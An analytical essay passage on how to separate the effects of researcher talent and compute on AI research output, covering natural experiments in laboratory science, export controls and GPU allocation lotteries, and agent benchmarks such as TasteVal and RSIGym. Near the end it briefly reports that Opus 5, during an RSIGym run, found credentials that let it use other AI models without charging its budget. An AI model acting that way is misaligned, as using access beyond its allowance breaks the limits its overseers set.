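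Scientists within 25 kilometres of the machine, which opened in January 2007, produced about 11 per cent more articles over 2000–2010 because of it, according to Helmers and Overman's summary for LSE, the London School of Economics. Output also rose among nearby researchers who did not use the machine. Daresbury's older synchrotron closed in August 2008, according to an earlier draft by Helmers and Overman (2013), so the comparison after that date may combine a gain near Oxford with a loss near Manchester. The data end less than four years after the opening, too early to show whether the gain lasted.

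Most of the gain came from additional scientists working in the area. Helmers and Overman conclude that proximity raised the inputs to research, not the productivity of individual scientists. The machine therefore changed both equipment and talent, and its total effect on an area's output includes the effect of the scientists it attracted. In the earlier example, including talent in this way doubled compute's estimated elasticity from 0.15 to 0.30. A government deciding where to build a computing centre might want the higher figure, because it includes the effect of the people the centre would attract.

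### When a star scientist dies

When a scientist dies suddenly, her collaborators lose her but keep their own laboratories. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) studied 112 eminent American life scientists who died unexpectedly, at an average age of 57. They followed 5,267 star-collaborator pairs and compared the collaborators with similar scientists whose eminent co-authors were still alive.

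The collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover. It fell more for those who worked on topics similar to the star's. It did not fall more for former trainees or for co-authors of stars with good connections to funding agencies, which suggests that losing the star's ideas hurt collaborators more than losing the star's influence. Lost access to equipment could still explain part of the decline, because people who worked on similar topics were also more likely to use the star's materials.

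Stars had an average of 47 collaborators in the data, so a 5 to 8 per cent drop in each collaborator's output equals the total output of about two to four of them. A model of movers would not count this contribution as part of the star's person effect. It would appear in her colleagues' output, and some of it would look like an advantage of the employer.

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied the research areas of 452 life scientists who died early. Collaborators published much less in those areas afterwards, but other scientists published 8.6 per cent more, and their additional papers were unusually likely to be highly cited. Losing a talented researcher can therefore reduce her collaborators' output without slowing the field by the same amount.

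### Possible natural experiments in AI

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to use export controls, allocation cutoffs, cluster outages, visa rules or the hiring raids of 2025 to separate the effects of talent and compute. Each could provide some evidence, though in every case something else changed as well.

American export controls have restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. A good study would compare Chinese labs that depended on the banned chips with similar labs that did not. *Fire and Mice* (Baruffaldi, Byrski and Gaessler, 2020) used a similar shortage in biology. A 1989 fire at the Jackson Laboratory, the world's largest breeder of research mice, killed about 400,000 mice, and the study could identify which scientists had relied on which strains. Affected scientists published more exploratory work on topics new to them.

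Labs short of chips may likewise turn to questions that need less compute, so a count of their papers could miss much of the damage. The labs' actual compute is also hard to measure. They could stockpile chips before the rules took effect, rent them abroad or buy them illegally, and until October 2023 they could legally buy versions that Nvidia had modified to comply. Suppose a lab's legal purchases fell by 80 per cent but its actual compute fell by only 40 per cent. If the true elasticity were 0.15, an analyst who used the legal purchases would estimate it at 0.05. Government support for Chinese labs and their use of published foreign models also changed over the same years, and these changes would hide more of compute's effect.

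Public allocations of GPU time would give cleaner results on a smaller scale. Review panels score proposals and give computing time to those above a cutoff. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff should be about equally talented, so a difference in their later output would come from the award. The elasticity is the gap in log output divided by the gap in log compute. If successful applicants had twice as much compute in total and produced 7 per cent more, the elasticity would be 0.068/0.693, or about 0.10.

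The calculation has to use the compute that both groups actually had. Some unsuccessful applicants will find chips elsewhere, and ignoring this would make compute look less useful than it is. An award may also bring prestige or technical support, which would make compute look more useful than it is. The results would apply to academics near the cutoff, who have far less compute than researchers at large companies.

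A cluster outage reduces compute for everyone at a lab while the staff stay the same, and hardware faults have little to do with how promising the research is. But most outages are too short to study. Losing a cluster for two weeks removes about 4 per cent of a year's compute, which would lower the year's output by 0.6 per cent at an elasticity of 0.15. Researchers can also spend that time writing papers or planning experiments and catch up afterwards, so even a precise estimate would understate the effect of a longer shortage.

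Visa rules change the supply of researchers rather than chips. For many years, the United States used a lottery to allocate H-1B work visas when applications exceeded the annual limit. Two companies with the same compute and the same number of applicants could end up with different numbers of staff by chance. Comparing them would identify the value of an extra employee, not of a more talented one. Universities are exempt from the limit, and large companies can employ unsuccessful applicants in other countries. The most eminent researchers can often get another kind of visa, so the lottery would provide the least evidence about the people whose talent matters most in this debate.

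In the summer of 2025, Meta recruited such researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other labs with the very large offers described earlier. The labs that lost staff kept their chips, so their losses resemble the German dismissals. But the researchers chose to leave, some perhaps because they thought their projects were going badly. Their old employers also raised pay and promoted others to keep the remaining staff. At Meta, the new researchers arrived while the company was increasing its spending on compute, so we can't use its later models to separate the effect of talent from that of compute.

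The effect might also be too small to see. If the departing researchers accounted for a tenth of a lab's talent, an elasticity of 0.30 would imply a 3 per cent fall in output. That change would be lost in the wide variation that Mertens and colleagues found between models from the same developer. Labs also release few models a year, and those released soon after the raids would largely have been the work of people who had since left. In medicine, the damage from losing a star researcher took several years to appear, according to MIT News. Individual records inside the labs, showing for example how often a team's experiments worked before and after its leader left, would be much more useful than model scores.

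### How much carries over from laboratory science

German universities recovered from bombing because they could replace what they had lost. An AI lab that loses some of its chips in an accident should also recover if it can buy or rent replacements, but that may be impossible during a worldwide shortage or under export controls. The universities' recovery is therefore poor evidence that AI labs could adapt to a lasting cut in compute.

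The fourfold difference between human and physical capital is also unlikely to hold for AI. Compute's share of OpenAI's research spending in 2024 was at least twice the share that equipment takes in most fields of American academic research, on the figures given earlier. Budgets are an imperfect guide to elasticities, but this gap suggests that a 10 per cent loss of equipment would do more harm at an AI lab, relative to a 10 per cent loss of staff, than it did at a German university. AI researchers can use a second cluster to run twice as many experiments or train a larger model, whereas a second microscope may add little for a biologist who already has one.

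The results about people probably apply better to AI. AI researchers also learn from each other's ideas, and an able colleague may be just as hard to replace. Spillovers might be stronger within companies and weaker between them than in medicine, because companies keep many of their methods secret.

New compute probably also attracts AI researchers, perhaps more strongly than the synchrotron attracted scientists. AI researchers can't run large experiments without compute, whereas academics from anywhere could use the synchrotron for free. Long-lasting changes in compute are therefore hard to interpret, because researchers move to the labs that have more of it, which changes the talent at each lab too. Brief changes don't lead people to move, but their effects are too small to measure. A GPU allocation of about a year comes closest to avoiding both problems, since it is long enough to produce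 results but too short for most people to change jobs over it.

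## Experiments that assign compute or hold it fixed

Suppose a funder recruits 260 researchers and tosses a coin for each to decide whether they get 100 or 1,000 GPU-hours for a project (a GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour). The assignment doesn't depend on talent, so the two groups will be about equally talented. Apart from chance, any difference in their average results comes from compute, so the funder can estimate the return to compute without measuring talent.

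In the earlier notation, random assignment sets sorting (δ) and contamination (κ) to zero, because compute in the trial is unrelated to talent or past records. A regression that includes a track record then gives compute a coefficient of β, however noisy the records are. If the funder assigns compute at random before anyone has pilot results, budgets can't depend on which projects look promising either.

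Experimenters cannot assign talent at random, so they can only compare people who already differ in it, and they need a way to tell who is more talented before the experiment starts.

### Two kinds of researcher and two budgets

The funder could test the researchers, split them into a stronger and a weaker half, and assign budgets at random within each half. These results are invented and are in units of improvement to a training method.

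| Researchers | 100 GPU-hours | 1,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 10 | 20 |
| Stronger | 15 | 36 |

Ten times the compute doubles the weaker researchers' output, which gives an elasticity of log 2/log 10, or 0.30. The same calculation gives 0.38 for the stronger researchers, who produce 1.5 times as much as the weaker ones on the small budget and 1.8 times as much on the large one.

Talent has no natural unit, so the table gives no elasticity for it. But we can express the difference in talent as an amount of compute. At an elasticity of 0.30, a weaker researcher would need nearly four times the small budget to match a stronger researcher with the small budget.

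Outside an experiment, an analyst would mostly see weaker researchers with small compute budgets and stronger researchers with large ones. Output would rise from 10 to 36 between the two groups, and if the analyst ignored talent, they would estimate compute's elasticity at 0.56.

The table also shows that extra compute helps stronger researchers more (2.4-fold against twofold). As with researchers who change labs, this pattern implies that σ is below 1 if a talented researcher is equivalent to several ordinary ones. But if talent makes each unit of compute go further, as *TasteVal* assumes, the same pattern implies that σ is above 1. This is because a good researcher would already have a larger effective compute budget, so if σ were below 1, more compute would help her proportionally less. An experiment that also assigned the number of people on each project could estimate σ without this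 ambiguity.

Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose that compute's true elasticity is 0.15 and that the natural logarithm of output has a standard deviation of 1 among researchers with the same budget. The funder would need about 130 people per budget to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect of a tenfold difference in compute at the usual 5 per cent significance level, and about 1,450 per budget for a twofold difference. Detecting an interaction as large as the one in the table would take nearly 3,800 people in total. The funder would need fewer people if each person did one project at each budget, in random order, because talent would cancel out of the comparison. However, people who had the large budget first could use what they learned in their second project.

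### Proposals, but no published trial

In 2025, Ho and Whitfill proposed giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much software innovation each achieved. They also proposed testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs work in large ones, since compute would be less of a bottleneck if they did. They warned that only a few organisations could run such tests at the frontier, because each would need as much compute as a frontier training run.

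Whitfill and Wu wrote in August 2025 that they planned randomised trials to estimate σ, but nobody appears to have published a completed trial by late 2026. Both also worked on the September 2026 model by Cunningham and colleagues, who still list such a trial among the data that labs could provide. Labs would give teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute, which Cunningham and colleagues note is expensive.

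They suggest two cheaper options. One is to run the experiment with AI labour instead of human labour. The other is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. The answers would fill in the same four cells as the experiment, with headcount in place of talent. If a manager expected 1.2 times the progress from doubling researchers and 1.3 times from doubling compute, a σ of 1 would imply 1.56 times from doubling both. An answer of 1.8 would suggest that researchers and compute are poor substitutes for each other. The answers would still be managers' beliefs, so they would have the same weaknesses as evidence from managers' budgets.

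### People at equal compute

A contest that gives everyone the same compute can measure talent but not the return to compute. For *TasteVal*, P-Zero Research recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two of them attempted each of eight tasks, which included choosing training data and fine-tuning models. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, a widely used AI chip, within a limit of 120 hours overall.

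The participants designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI coding agent wrote and ran everyone's code. This removes differences in engineering support as well as in compute. Models attempted the same tasks under the same rules. Each model's multiplier is the compute used in the best human attempt divided by the compute the model needed to match that attempt's score. A model that needs 20 hours of compute to match a score that took the expert 40 has a multiplier of 2. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.15 to 4.37.

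A similar contest could provide the uncontaminated measure of talent that the earlier statistical correction required. It would need far more than three experts per task, and each researcher would have to attempt several tasks because a single score depends partly on luck. If luck accounted for half the variation in scores on one task, averaging over four tasks would reduce its share to a fifth. A human attempt cost about $9,100 on average, mostly for the expert's time, so testing 260 researchers on four tasks each would cost about $9.5 million. That is a lot for a university, but about 0.2 per cent of what OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024.

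Contest scores may still reflect resources that people had in the past. A researcher from a rich lab may have learned there which methods work. If that made her a better researcher, it counts as talent as defined here, but if she only remembers a trick that solves the task, she is using her old lab's technique. New tasks make remembered tricks less useful, and P-Zero Research wrote its tasks from scratch and keeps them secret.

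Training speed-runs are less useful for ranking people. Entrants try to train a small model to a set standard in as little time or as few steps as possible. The rules restrict the final run but not the number of trial runs, so a record partly reflects how much compute the entrant had for experiments.

In *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, the AI company Prime Intellect tested 18 models as research agents and gave each one the same hardware, eight H200 chips. It did 153 runs in total. The agents had to train a language model with 124 million parameters in as few steps as possible, starting from a method that needed 3,290 steps. The human record was 2,600. Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps, closing 82 per cent of the gap between the starting method and the human record. Anthropic's Opus 5 closed 54 per cent, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol closed 36 per cent.

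The models found similar ideas, but the stronger ones tested them more carefully. Weaker models abandoned an idea after a single run or a crash caused by their own code, while stronger models repeated experiments with borderline results and returned to rejected ideas when the rest of the method had changed. Prime Intellect found that the ranking barely changed when it compared models after the same number of experiments instead of the same number of hours, so the better models' lead did not come simply from running more experiments.

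The final scores exaggerate some of the differences between models, though. Prime Intellect usually ran each model at least three times and continued the best run beyond 24 hours only if it looked promising. Fable 5's best run lasted almost nine days and Opus 5's less than three. After 24 hours, Fable 5 had closed 41 per cent of the gap and Opus 5 had closed 36 per cent, a difference of 5 percentage points, compared with 28 in the final scores. Because promising runs got more compute, the final scores mix the effect of compute with that of promise. The same happens when labs give more compute to their best projects.

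### Running the same researcher twice

Unlike a person, a copy of an AI agent can repeat a project with no memory of the first attempt. An experimenter can therefore run the same agent on the same project with several compute budgets. This holds talent fixed, so the experimenter needs only enough repetitions to average out luck.

Studies from 2026 have begun to do this. *RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) came close to the two-by-two design. It had two agents, Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, improve a smaller AI model with a budget of $500 or $1,000 for training and testing. The table shows the improved model's success rate on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks.

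| Agent | $500 budget | $1,000 budget |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 27.0% | 21.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 22.1% | 24.0% |

Doubling the budget appears to have hurt the better agent and reversed the ranking. But each cell had only one run, so luck could explain the whole pattern. On a second benchmark, a set of software bugs to fix, both agents did better with the larger budget. Meng and colleagues conclude that the four comparisons show no trend.

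In *RSI Arena* (2026), ten agents each had up to 1,000 GPU-hours to train a model. None used its whole budget, and use ranged from 19 hours to about 1,000. The correlation between hours used and people's ratings of the resulting models was −0.21. Agents whose first attempts failed may have used more compute because they had to keep trying, so this correlation doesn't mean that compute was useless. The experimenter chooses the limit, but the agent chooses how much of it to use, so only a comparison by limit is free of confounding.

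Other studies changed the limit for a single agent. In *AI Research Preference Models* (2026), an agent runs quick pilot experiments to predict which research candidates will do best. With a limit of five minutes, it was right 78.5 per cent of the time. Raising the limit sixfold, to 30 minutes, added 4.3 percentage points (82.8 per cent), and raising it a further eightfold, to four hours, added only 1.2 (84.0 per cent). *ResearchGym* (2026) reports that agents usually stopped making much progress after about nine hours and spent much of the remaining time on retries, debugging and near-repeats of earlier experiments.

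These results suggest that an agent's return to compute falls as its budget grows, so an elasticity measured at one budget may not hold at another. The fall may be smaller for better agents. On *TasteVal*, 21 per cent of runs by the older GPT-5 improved their solution in the last quarter of the budget, compared with 43 per cent of runs by Fable 5.1. This is consistent with the interaction in the invented table, although these percentages don't measure how much the solutions improved.

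*AIRA_2* (2026) gives a formula for how an agent system's score, P, depends on the number of subagents, N, and on time, t:

P = 100g/(g + 1), where g = α × log(γt + 1) × log(βN + 1)

The Greek letters are constants fitted to the data, not elasticities. In this formula, subagents and time are each useless without the other. The researchers chose the formula because it has these properties, so a good fit is weak evidence that they hold. More subagents also use more GPU time, so N combines labour with compute.

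The same approach can isolate technique. *FML-bench* (2026) compares six research strategies on 18 tasks, using the same model and a budget of 100 steps for each, so differences in the results must come from the strategies or from luck. *From Search to Research* (2026) tests each of its models at several budgets on finance research, to find out whether a longer search lets a weaker model catch up. A single experiment that varied models, strategies and budgets could separate the effects of talent, technique and compute, which no dataset on human researchers does.

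Copies of a model are equally able only if they have the same settings, including how long they think. The compute budget in *TasteVal* doesn't include the compute a model uses to think. When the experimenters made Opus 5 think for longer between experiments, its estimated compute efficiency rose by 38 per cent, though the interval includes zero improvement. Experimenters should therefore fix the amount of thinking or treat it as a separate input. Otherwise, an agent with a larger budget might also have more time to think, and experimenters would attribute the benefit of that thinking to experimental compute.

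### Small tasks and real research

All these tasks are much smaller than the projects that advance frontier AI. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, built RE-Bench in 2024 to compare agents with human experts, and describes it in its *AI R&D Evaluation Report*. METR acknowledges that the RE-Bench tasks have a smaller scope, clearer goals and faster feedback than real research engineering. Such a test can't show whether a researcher is good at choosing problems or at working for months without a clear measure of success.

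To make its tasks less tidy, *TasteVal* hid the scoring method for four of them, so models had to work out what counted as progress. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither fall was statistically significant. Opus 5 was about eight times as efficient as Opus 4.5 on the original tasks and about nine times as efficient on the harder ones, so the ranking of researchers may carry over to less tidy work better than the absolute scores do.

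It is less clear that these tests measure inventiveness. An AI reviewer examined 540 of the models' submissions on *TasteVal* and found no component that was new to the literature. The human experts' official submissions contained none either, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent something. If the best researchers matter mainly because of rare inventions, short contests will make talent look less important than it is. Longer trials would help, but they would need many more participants, because rare successes make average output more variable.

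Short trials can understate the value of compute too. A researcher given ten times her usual compute may spend the first month learning how to use it. Letting researchers practice with the extra compute before their output is measured would reduce this problem.

Small budgets also leave out the skills needed to run thousands of chips at once, so an able manager of large training runs might get an ordinary score on *TasteVal*. Only a trial that gave teams large clusters could measure those skills, and few organisations other than the leading labs could run one. A *TasteVal* multiplier of 2 means reaching a result in half the time on one chip, which isn't the same as reaching it with half as many chips. With more time, a researcher can learn from each result before choosing the next experiment, while a larger cluster only lets her run more experiments in each round.

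A trial could cost those labs much less than the price of the compute it uses, since they already own or rent that compute and have to divide it among their researchers anyway. A lab could fund its best proposals as usual, reject the worst, and choose among the rest by lottery. Suppose it allocated $45 million of compute by lottery, about 1 per cent of what OpenAI spent in 2024 on everything except final training runs. If that compute were 20 per cent less productive than it would have been under the managers' own choices, the trial would cost the lab $9 million. The results would apply only to projects of middling promise. Teams would also have to keep to their budgets, without borrowing chips from colleagues. AI agents can also get around their budgets. Meng and colleagues had to stop one run after Opus 5 found credentials that let it use other AI models without charging its budget.

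Agents make much larger samples affordable. A run by Opus 5.5 on *TasteVal* cost $282, about a thirtieth as much as a human attempt. But agents may not respond to compute as people do. In the *TasteVal* transcripts the experimenters reviewed, the best human participants first measured how much results varied by chance, and later ignored improvements smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether the result was due to chance. It also seldom stopped early, and it combined several training runs in one experiment, while people usually changed one thing at a time.

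Some of these habits are easy to change. *ComputeWise* (2026) tested three Claude models on nine tasks chosen because agents wasted GPU time on them. Without help, the models used on average about 90 per cent more GPU time than an efficient schedule would have. A program that helped them manage their experiments cut the excess by about nine tenths. If agents waste the same proportion of their compute at every budget, the waste doesn't affect the estimated elasticity. If they waste a larger proportion at larger budgets, their return to compute will look lower than a careful researcher's.

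Researchers could test how well agents stand in for people by giving both the same tasks at two or three compute budgets. If extra compute helped both about equally on small projects, using agents in larger trials would be more reasonable, though agents and people could still differ on longer work. Such differences matter less for forecasts of a feedback loop in which AI systems do all the research, because those forecasts depend on the agents' own return to compute.
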